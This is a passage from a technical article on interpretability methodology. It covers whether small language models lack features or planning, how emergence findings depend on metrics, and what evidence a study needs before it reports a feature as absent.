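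The correction also assumes that the controls are as hard to find as the other concepts. The controls are often easier to find, because the features researchers know best tend to be common and strong. If the search detects 20% of the controls in the small model but only 10% of the other concepts that the model has, then the model has all of the other concepts, and the trend reverses.

Having few controls also makes the estimate imprecise. If the search finds 10 of 50 controls, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 11% to 33%. The estimate for the small model could then be anywhere from 30% to 89%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the share of concepts found.

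### Neurons in seven Pythia models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) is an early study of how features change with model size. They examined seven models from the Pythia family, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same data. They looked for more than 100 features, such as a word's part of speech, the programming language of a file and a person's occupation. Each probe could use at most k neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. They lowered k from 256 to 1 to see how few neurons were enough to detect each feature.

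On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the features followed different patterns:

- Facts about people and some types of context, such as programming languages, had a dedicated neuron only in sufficiently large models.
- Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number of neurons at every size.
- Some very simple features, such as capitalisation, seemed to need more neurons in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features split. A large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.
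- Other features gained or lost dedicated neurons with no clear pattern.

A model can represent a feature without giving it its own neuron. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fired on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identified the phrase reliably, but the sum of the three did so almost perfectly. The facts that seemed to appear with scale may therefore have been present in the small models too, spread over several neurons. The search for the best single neuron also had over 40 times as many candidates in the largest model (about 524,000 neurons) as in the smallest (about 12,000).

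Splitting can cause the opposite error, in which a feature seems to fade as models grow. If a larger model has separate neurons for individual sports, a one-neuron probe for "athlete" gets worse even though the model represents athletes in more detail. Precision and recall help identify such cases, because a neuron with high precision and low recall probably represents something narrower than the concept being searched for.

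The choice of what to measure can even reverse the trend across model sizes. Switching off one neuron for French raised the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text by 8%, while switching off one in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.2%. By this measure, French looks like a stronger feature in the small model, probably because the large model spreads the feature over more neurons.

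### A jump at 410 million parameters

Later work on the same family found a much sharper pattern. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, trained a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-12B's activations for exam questions, with 512 latents and only one allowed to be active per question. They rotated the activations of nine smaller models to match those of the 12-billion-parameter model as closely as possible, then counted how many of the reliably labelled latents fired. Fewer than 5% fired in models with up to 160 million parameters, but about 95% fired at 410 million. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

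The tool may explain much of this jump. The autoencoder learned the largest model's directions, so it can find a concept in a smaller model only if the rotation aligns that model's directions with them. One measure of how well the rotated activations match is the correlation between their pairwise cosine similarities. It is only 0.34 for the smallest model and rises sharply from 410 million parameters onward, which is also where the concepts appear.

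Limiting the autoencoder to one active latent at a time makes the problem worse. Some latent always fires, so a count below 5% means that nearly every question activated either one of the same few labelled latents or a latent without a reliable label. This could happen if a small model's activations all share a large common component, even when the rest of each activation clearly separates physics from history.

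A similar analysis over the course of training gives another reason for doubt. The share of active concepts in Pythia-12B fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000. The model is unlikely to have lost and regained so many concepts so quickly. More likely, its activations moved away from the directions that the autoencoder had learned from the finished model, then toward them.

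The concepts are also broad, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Economic Growth Factors". Sarkar and Deka found that topics about this broad could be read from a network with only 128 dimensions, the width of the smallest Pythia model. Separate probes for each model, with positive controls, would be a much better test of whether the small models lack these concepts.

### Do sudden abilities come from the metric?

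Researchers have had a similar dispute about abilities. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating from small models could not predict it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

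In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α with α negative. The chance of getting one token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. When L = 5, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises this accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, so a score that gives partial credit reveals much of the ability before accuracy does.

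In the addition example, if each answer has three digits and each digit is one token, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Per-digit accuracy then rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models and 13 between the last two, so the improvement does not speed up. The jump looks sudden partly because there is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

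A small test set can also make a weak ability look absent. A model with 3% accuracy has about a 54% chance of getting every question wrong on a 20-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic questions, even the smallest scored above chance. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent on a large benchmark appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that some reported jumps were artefacts, but not that real jumps are impossible.

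Some jumps remain when the metric changes. In experiments by Du and colleagues, models stayed at chance on two sets of exam questions until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability the models assigned to the correct answer, a continuous measure, had the same turning point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including vocabulary and word length.

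*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify jumps. The score divides the total change by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score 8.5, which is below their cutoff, although most people would call the step from 20% to 90% a jump.

### Jumps that depend on the random seed

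Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits neither side neatly. They trained small transformers on addition, using 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump.

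They found the same division in a real language model. They reset part of the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B 80 times, each time retraining the model on a mixture of news and exam questions. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others almost never used it. All runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format.

If features behave the same way, a feature can be truly absent from one small model and present in another with the same size and training data. Developers usually release only one model per size, so a comparison across a family can't separate the effect of size from chance. Even if ten small models with different seeds all lack a feature, the 95% confidence limit still allows up to 26% of small models trained the same way to have it.

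The evidence as of 2026 indicates that all-or-nothing metrics and small tests explain many, but not all, of the reported jumps in ability. Even a real jump in one series of models need not mark the smallest size that can learn the ability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of data, and whether a mechanism explains it. Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability emergent only if the model has also formed new internal representations that simplify the task. By that standard, claims about emergence depend on measurements of features, which can have the same threshold problem as all-or-nothing metrics.

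### Thresholds in feature searches

Searches for features usually end in a yes or a no. A latent counts if its explanation names the concept, if its F1 is above 0.9, or if its cosine similarity with a known direction is above 0.7. Suppose that the average similarity between concepts and their best latents rises steadily across four model sizes, and that individual concepts vary around this average with a normal distribution. With a threshold of 0.7, the shares found are:

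| Average similarity | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found, if concepts vary little (standard deviation 0.05) | 0.1% | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Found, if concepts vary a lot (standard deviation 0.20) | 23% | 40% | 60% | 77% |

The averages are the same in both cases, but only the similar concepts seem to appear suddenly. When many unrelated concepts appear at the same model size, as in the Pythia study by Sawmya and colleagues, the cause may be that something they all share, such as how well the tool fits, has crossed the threshold.

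Averages can also hide real jumps. If each of 100 features appears abruptly but at a different model size, their average strength rises smoothly. Readers can see both patterns if a study reports the strength of every feature at every size, along with the values for random directions and positive controls.

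## Do small models lack planning, or is their planning only hard to detect?

Two studies published in 2026 seem to disagree about whether small models plan ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that, among Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently wrote "an" before "accountant", and they concluded that planning emerges with scale. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues called planning a universal mechanism and reported it in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. The two teams used different models and methods, and "planning" covers more than one ability.

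### Forward and backward planning

Both studies follow up a finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, so the planned word had influenced them. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected a latent for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

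Even in this model, Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They note that the tool may have missed such latents in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan.

In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also affects the words before it. A model could plan forward without planning backward. For example, when it completes "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin" and later write it because of that representation, but it would write "is" next even without the representation.

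Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence for both, and one of their experiments shows why. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

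### The right noun after the wrong article

The test of articles used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, and the correct article was "an" for 105 of them. Recall, the share of these 105 for which a model wrote "an", was zero for the two smallest models and rose smoothly with model size to above 0.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The size at which models succeed depends on the task. In another test, the prompt describes five dogs, four of which leave, and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is" because one dog remains. The 8-billion-parameter model always got this right, although its recall of "an" was much lower. The 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the two smallest failed. Training also matters. The results above are for the chat versions of the models. The base versions with 1.7 billion or more parameters wrote "an" correctly more often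 than the chat versions, so the 1.7-billion-parameter base model must sometimes succeed where its chat version never does.

The small models can usually predict the correct next word. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smallest models produced the intended noun fairly often. In the counting task, small models gave the right number even after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

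This rules out poor arithmetic as the reason for the wrong verb, but it doesn't show that the small models had computed the number before they wrote the verb. They may have computed it only afterward. To tell these cases apart, we need to look at the activations before the verb or article.

### Planning that is too weak to change the output

Hanna and Ameisen counted the latents for the planned noun on prompts that call for "an":

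| Parameters | Prompts where the model wrote "an" | Prompts where it wrote "a" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | no such prompts | very few planning latents |
| 4 and 8 billion | many | far fewer |
| 14 billion | many | slightly fewer |

Switching these latents off made a correct "an" less likely, as in the accountant example. On prompts where a model wrongly wrote "a", Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the latents' activations by five, which made "an" much more likely. This worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, with slightly larger gains in larger models. Multiplying the activations of randomly chosen latents by five didn't help.

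A simple calculation shows how a model can have such a representation and still choose the wrong article. Suppose that a model prefers "a" by 2 units of log-odds, because "a" is more common in English, and that its representation of "accountant" adds s units in favour of "an". Then

P(an) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − s))

With s = 0.5, the probability of "an" is 18%, so the model writes "a". Multiplying s by five raises the probability to 62%, and the model writes "an". If the signal s grew steadily with model size, it would therefore change the model's choice only once it exceeded 2. This also explains why neither intervention had much effect on prompts that call for "a", since the model would write "a" there anyway.

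The latents might instead have made "an" more likely directly, if the direction for "accountant" resembled the one for "an". To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment while holding all other latents fixed. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through later steps, such as latents that promote "a" or "an". This is good evidence of backward planning, though only one word ahead.

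The amplification test provides much less evidence about the two smallest models. Multiplying a latent by five does nothing if the latent is inactive, and these models had very few active planning latents. If they represent the noun in a form that the transcoders didn't capture, this test can't detect it.

The transcoders did miss features elsewhere. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that depends on the noun, much as English speakers say "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen found latents for many planned nouns but often no latent for the specific measure word. When they swapped the noun latents between ten example sentences, the measure word changed as expected in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. The effect fell by about half when they held later steps fixed, so something in the later layers was helping to choose the measure word, even where the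 transcoders had no latent for it. In the counting task, latents for planned numbers above three were less common, and they say they can't tell whether the models lack these features or the transcoders miss them.

### Rhymes in Qwen-3

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and checked whether each model's second line rhymed. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and smaller models rhymed less often.

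The transcoders showed little planning in the larger models. These models write most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end, latents that detect an approaching line ending make the models attend back to the end of the first line, where latents for the rhyming sound are active. This carries the sound forward, and the models pick a word that rhymes.

A test for forward planning suppressed the rhyme latents at the end of the first line and amplified those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a large effect because these models rhymed only about 60% of the time without intervention.

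To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without this intervention, removed the last word of each, and had the model fill it in while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the altered lines had set up the new rhyme, the model should have produced a rhyming word more often after them than after the original lines, but it did equally well with both. The intervention had changed the words in the middle of the lines, and in the two larger models it changed them more than random sampling did, but apparently not in a way that made the rhyme easier.

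This null result is weaker than it looks, because the rule for finding rhyme latents can miss some of them. The rule requires the ten tokens that activate a latent most strongly to be short and mostly different from each other, and at least seven of them to start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. Hanna and Ameisen say this rule has fairly high precision but "only moderate recall". Any rhyme latent it missed kept its original value and continued to promote the old rhyme.

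The test also left strong cues in place, since the model still had the first line in its context and the steering was already pushing it toward the new rhyme. These cues could make a modest contribution from the middle of the second line hard to detect. Hanna and Ameisen report that the results for their larger models tended to support backward planning.

They also found a more local form of planning. In a few couplets, a latent for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they used such latents to steer models on unrelated stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases, such as "had a recurring dream" when the target word was "dream". Larger models did this more, but even the 14-billion-parameter model wrote the target word in a coherent sentence, with suitable words leading up to it, only about 10% of the time.

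### One steering vector in 23 models

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on a wider range of models. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both base and chat versions. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they collected 85 first lines that end in that sound. They averaged the activations at one layer and one token, and subtracted the average for one sound from the average for another:

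v = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They then added v to the activation at that token while the model read a new first line. For example, after "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote a line ending in "sing". When steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In nearly every model, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced a correct one. Steering was much less effective only in the base models Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without it.

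To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test. They took a second line that the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word. The model then filled in the last word without seeing the first line, so nothing indicated a poem or a rhyme. If the model had prepared for the rhyme, the new word should belong to the right rhyming group more often than chance, and it did in all 23 models. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

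Topic alone could explain the unsteered result, without any planning. If the first line ends in "night", both lines are likely to be about darkness or the moon, and a line about the moon may end in "light" or "bright". Steering partly controls for this, because the rest of the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. But the steering vector is an average over lines that end in words like "night", so it may carry some of their typical meaning as well as their sound.

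The regeneration test also can't show how early planning begins, because it removes only the last word. If a model represents "night" three words before the end and writes "in the" to lead up to it, the line will pass the test. This is close to what Hanna and Ameisen saw in Qwen-3, where the rhyme starts to have an effect near the end of the line and a few latents prepare short phrases. The two sets of couplet results are therefore compatible if most small models prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words.

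### Does the last word of a line contain a plan?

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, usually in early layers. These layers mostly represent the word the model has just read, so changing "brick" into something like "pain" in them is similar to changing the word in the prompt. The model would then rhyme with "pain" even if it did no planning and only looked back at that word when it needed a rhyme.

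Ma and Rui ran an experiment that makes this problem clear. They replaced the activations at the last word, in all layers at once, with those from a line that ends in a different word. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the new word:

| Parameters | Qwen3 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1% | not tested | not tested |
| 1 to 1.7 billion | 15% | 37% | 59% |
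| 3 to 4 billion | 42% | 78% | 87% |
| 8 to 14 billion | 53% and 63% | 90% | 79% |
| 27 billion and above | 76% | 85% | 75% |

Replacing a word's activations in every layer is nearly the same as replacing the word itself, so these rates mostly measure how often each model rhymes with a word it has read. The 1% for the smallest Qwen3 model isn't evidence that it fails to plan, because a model that hardly ever rhymes would score close to zero whether or not it planned.

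The table also shows large differences between model families. At about 1 billion parameters, Llama-3 rhymed with the new word almost four times as often as a somewhat larger Qwen3 model. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the chat version of Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than that of Qwen3 8B. Researchers who tested only Qwen3 could therefore conclude that rhyming, and any planning that depends on it, starts at a much larger size than they would if they tested Gemma or Llama.

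The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from earlier words. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui also steered there and saw the same contrast between models as in their patching test. Steering in the most effective layers produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions from Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in those from Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

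Size alone can't explain this pattern, because a 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break and a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found an autoencoder latent that fires on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line with that rhyme. It doesn't fire on the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. A latent in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the same words but doesn't distinguish this rhyme from others at the line break. Because the Llama autoencoder can detect the sound, its failure to distinguish the rhyme at the line break is better evidence of absence than a search that found no rhyme latent anywhere.

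Even when a model uses the line break, it may have a backup. Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the line break, and the model still rhymed and planned well. It also did well when they blocked only the last word, but it failed when they blocked both. A researcher who removed the information from only one of these tokens and saw little change could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that token.

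### Planning a sound or planning a word

The latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent particular words, while the vectors of Maar and colleagues represent groups of rhyming words. A model could plan to rhyme with "night" without having chosen a particular word, such as "light".

Maar and colleagues tested this difference by steering two models at the line break toward either "light" or "night". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering toward a rhyming sound. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. This is plausible but not established, because they tested only two models, from different generations, and based the steering vectors on a handful of prompts.

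A study of Gemma-2-2B shows that the result of a search for planning can depend on whether the search looks for a planned sound or a planned word. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the model's chat version the line about the carrot, and it answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a latent as evidence of planning only if it promoted a specific later word. Suppressing the latent early also had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the line.

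No latent met all the conditions, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model improvises. Latents for "habit" affected the output only at the final step. But the network of latents that contributed to that step included some for sounds, such as "et". A plan to end the line with a certain sound, but not with a particular word, would have failed their first condition.

The same method did find planning when Gemma-2-2B wrote computer code. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python has index 1. A latent for "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote that digit. When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. The method can therefore detect planning in this small model, which makes the null result for the poem somewhat more credible. But planning in code and in rhyme may use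 different kinds of features, and the null result comes from one couplet.

### Articles in all 23 models

The most direct conflict concerns the articles "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues also steered models between nouns such as "eye" and "heart" while the models read a question. Steering toward "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common before the model wrote the noun, and steering toward "eye" did the reverse. This held in all 23 models, including those with 1 billion parameters.

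Several differences make this an easier test than the one the small Qwen-3 models failed:

- Maar and colleagues measured whether the share of each article shifted, while Hanna and Ameisen checked whether the model chose the right one. A weak signal can shift the shares without changing the more likely choice.
- They kept questions that at least two of three small models could answer.
- Their prompts included two solved examples, one with "a" and one with "an". Hanna and Ameisen included one example chosen at random, which would have used "a" about three times out of four.
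- Steering adds a vector, so it can strengthen a feature that is weak or inactive. Multiplying a latent can't do this.

The shift in articles may also overstate backward planning. The vector is the difference between questions whose answers start with "an" and those whose answers start with "a", so it could directly favor one article as well as carry information about the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested for such a shortcut in Qwen-3, but Maar and colleagues did not test for one with articles.

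A related check on the counting task in Gemma 3 27B used a question with seven keys, of which four were lost. Steering toward the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When only "is" was added to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have carried information about the number itself. But this example was favourable, and on average steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

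### How the best location affects the result

Maar and colleagues reported each model's result at the layer and token where steering worked best. This is fairer to small models than using the location that works in a large one, but picking the best of many locations raises the measured effect slightly by chance. A model with 30 layers and two tokens has 60 locations to test. If steering works equally well at all of them and the measurements are independent, the best result will be on average about 2.3 standard errors above the true value. For a rate of 5% measured on 1,000 independent couplets, that is 1.6 percentage points. The actual increase is larger because each set of 1,000 couplets came from only 20 first lines, but it is still far too small to explain the strong steering effects in most models.

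The larger problem is that steering at the best location can work for different reasons in different models, and a single score per model hides this difference. Steering scores well in Llama because it changes the word that the model later attends to. In Gemma 3 27B, steering also works at the line break, where the model has stored the rhyme for later use.

Maar and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Hanna and Ameisen, because both found weaker planning in smaller models. They are right about the trend, but the studies differ on backward planning in couplets, which one found in every model and the other did not clearly find in any.

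### What is absent, weak or undetected

The behaviour is absent in some small models. The chat versions of Qwen-3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote "an" on none of the 105 prompts that called for it. By the rule of three, they would write it on fewer than about 3% of similar prompts. Some models with 1 billion parameters can rhyme, so this result does not extend to all models of that size or all planning tasks.

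Amplifying forward planning for a noun corrects many of the mistakes made by the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the planning is present in them but often too weak. It has not been detected in the two smallest models. For rhymes, information at the end of the first line affects the second line in models with 1 billion parameters or more, but this information may be only the sound of a word already read, which would hardly count as a plan. Most of the models tested, including some very large ones, probably do not store a rhyme at the line break and use it from there.

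In Qwen-3, backward planning over one word, where the model chooses an article to fit a noun it has planned, is weak at 4 and 8 billion parameters and reliable at 14 billion. The shift in articles suggests that a weak form exists at 1 billion parameters in other model families, unless the steering vector promotes the article directly. In couplets, small models probably prepare for a rhyme over the last few words. There is no good evidence that they choose a specific word at the start of a line and write toward it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes does, but nobody has searched thoroughly enough to show that they don't.

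Researchers could next apply the steering method of Maar and colleagues to the two smallest Qwen-3 models, on the prompts that those models failed. If adding a vector for "accountant" made them write "an", and holding later steps fixed removed this effect, then even these models would have the connection from noun to article. They would have failed because they represented the noun too weakly or too late.

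## What must a study show before it reports a feature as absent?

The two planning studies disagreed partly because each team set its own standard for what counts as planning. Researchers who want to report a feature as absent should define what counts as that feature before they search. They then have to show that the search would probably have found the feature if the model had it.

### State the claim and the smallest effect that matters

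A study that reports a feature as absent should name the model, location, feature and dataset, and say whether it means that the feature can't be read at that location or only that the model doesn't use it. It should also state how large a difference in activations it can rule out. Two sets of texts almost always produce slightly different activations, so an experiment can show that the difference is smaller than some stated amount, but not that it is exactly zero.

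Researchers should justify the threshold below which they treat a signal as negligible. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight language models from the same performance tier and treats differences below 5 percentage points as negligible, because the gap to another tier is 30 to 48 points. It repeats the test with thresholds of 3 and 7 points. For a feature found in a large model, researchers could subtract a growing fraction of its direction and note the remaining strength at which it stops affecting the output. A signal weaker than that would probably not matter in the small model either, although small models may respond to weaker signals than large ones do.

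### Count what the search finds when the answer is known

For some trained models, researchers already know some of the features from other evidence, so they can measure how much a search misses. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied two models trained only on lists of moves, one for chess and one for Othello. Linear probes can still recover nearly the whole board position from the activations, so the activations contain hundreds of known properties, such as a knight on f3.

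The team trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders for each game. For each property, they took the latent that matched it best and averaged the F1 scores. They also tried to rebuild the board from all the latents that predicted some property with at least 95% precision. These are the best scores:

| | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Best single latents | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Best single latents, model with random parameters | 0.11 | 0.27 |
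| Board rebuilt from many latents | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Best linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries kept most of the information about the board but often had no dedicated latent for a given property. A search for a single latent would therefore miss many properties that a search using several latents would find.

The Othello score of 0.52 for single latents may need correcting. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) used the same scoring method in *From States to Dynamics* and noticed that it divides by 192 properties but leaves out the 64 that concern empty squares, so the score can't exceed 0.667. If this also applies to the original result, 0.52 corresponds to an average F1 of 0.78.

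The random model's score suggests that the faulty division does apply. Each player's discs cover about a quarter of the board on average, so a latent that is always on would have an F1 of about 0.40 for a typical property. The faulty division would lower that to 0.27, which is exactly what the random model scored. Even the corrected score of 0.78 measures the average quality of match, not the share of properties that the dictionaries found.

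The rate also varies between autoencoders. Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on one layer of the Othello model, with L0 between about 180 and 260. Scores for rebuilding the board ranged from 0.46 to 0.94.

### Match the controls in strength too

A reasonable positive control can be badly misleading, as a study of ordinary language shows. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject. Earlier work had identified the attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) that solve this task.

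The team computed a supervised feature for each name in each role by averaging the activations for prompts with that name and subtracting the average for all prompts. Swapping these features changed the model's predictions much as swapping the names in the prompt did, so the features are good evidence of what the model represents.

One attention head represents and uses the names of both the subject and the indirect object. The best autoencoder for this head had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects, but no autoencoder had one for more than 10% of the subjects. A researcher who used indirect objects as controls would have divided 10% by 85% and concluded that the head represents only 12% of the subjects.

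The subject and indirect-object features occur equally often, in the same sentences and at the same place in the model, but the subject features are slightly weaker. As Makelov and colleagues removed a larger fraction of the indirect-object features from the activations, autoencoders found more of the subject features. Controls should therefore match the target in strength as well as in frequency and kind. Researchers can't know the strength of a feature that may not exist, so the best substitute is the smallest strength that would matter.

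A study also needs many controls to establish a high detection rate. Even if the search finds every control, researchers need at least 59 of them to be 95% confident that the rate is above 95%. If it finds all of 20 controls, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is above 86%.

### Plant a direction of known strength

Researchers could get controls of any strength by adding a feature themselves. No one seems to have published a full recovery curve of this kind for a language model, so what follows is a proposal:

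1. Choose a random direction v of length one and a random half of the texts.
2. Add s · v to the activations for those texts, where s is the planted strength.
3. Run the whole search as if v were unknown, and record whether it finds v.
4. Repeat with many directions and several values of s.

The recovery curve plots the share of planted directions that the search finds against their strength, s. If the search finds 95% of those planted at the smallest strength that matters, a null result is informative. If it finds only 20%, the researchers should improve the search before they interpret its failure. To test a dictionary, they would have to add the planted direction v to its training activations only as often as the target concept occurs.

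The curve will usually overstate how well the search finds real features. A planted direction is either on or off and is unrelated to the model's other features, while a real feature may vary in strength, lie on a curve in activation space or belong to a hierarchy. Researchers can make the test harder by planting v only in texts where a more general feature is active, which would reveal losses from absorption. Planting also can't show whether a search would detect that the model uses a feature, because the model never learned to use v.

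### Test for equivalence

Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.53 on 250 held-out texts, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.59. Before the experiment, the researchers decided that an AUC within 0.05 of chance would not matter. The interval includes 0.50, so an ordinary significance test finds no evidence of the feature. An equivalence test requires the whole interval to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. This interval extends to 0.59, so the feature could still be strong enough to matter, and the result is inconclusive.

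With 4,000 texts, the same AUC would have an interval of about 0.515 to 0.545, and both test results would change. The significance test would detect a signal, and the equivalence test would show that it is too weak to matter.

The usual method is TOST ("two one-sided tests"). One test has to reject an AUC of 0.55 or more, and the other has to reject an AUC of 0.45 or less, each at the 5% level. If there is no signal, a probe needs about 1,150 held-out texts for an 80% chance of passing both. With too few texts, a study should report the result as "underpowered", as Hai and Li recommend for probes.

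*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) applies this distinction to a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For Qwen3-4B, a 196-item free-form test ruled out a position effect larger than 4.5 percentage points, which the paper calls a confirmed null. The multiple-choice version had fewer items and could rule out only effects above 15.2 points, so the paper calls that result unresolved.

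Researchers disagree about whether to fix in advance the margin within which an effect counts as absent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) requires it, since any evaluation will fail to find a difference if it is small enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data support, which avoids an arbitrary choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins, but treats them only as bounds on the effect and calls a result inconclusive if the bound is too wide. This last approach seems right, because a bound lets readers apply their own threshold, but a margin chosen after seeing the data can't justify the word "absent", since some margin is always wide enough to pass.

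A study that reports a feature as absent from many locations must pass the test at every one of them. It doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the claim, but it does need more data. With 240 locations and independent results, an 80% chance of passing at all of them requires about 3,300 texts, compared with 1,150 for a single location.

### Combine methods that fail for different reasons

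If two methods each miss 40% of features and their misses are independent, both miss 16%. If they miss the same features, both miss 40%. In general, for two methods with the same miss rate m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

Misses are correlated when both methods often miss the same kind of feature. Suppose that 60% of features are common and 40% are rare, and that each method misses 10% of the common ones and 85% of the rare ones. Each then misses 40% overall. Researchers most need the combined search for rare features, but even if the two methods' misses are independent within each group, the combined search still misses 72% of the rare features and 29.5% of all features.

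Running the same method again often helps little. Makelov and colleagues tried 16 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity penalty on the head described above, and none found more than 10% of the subjects. But Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that autoencoders trained with different random seeds agree less on rare features than on common ones, so a second run with a new seed may find a rare feature that the first missed.

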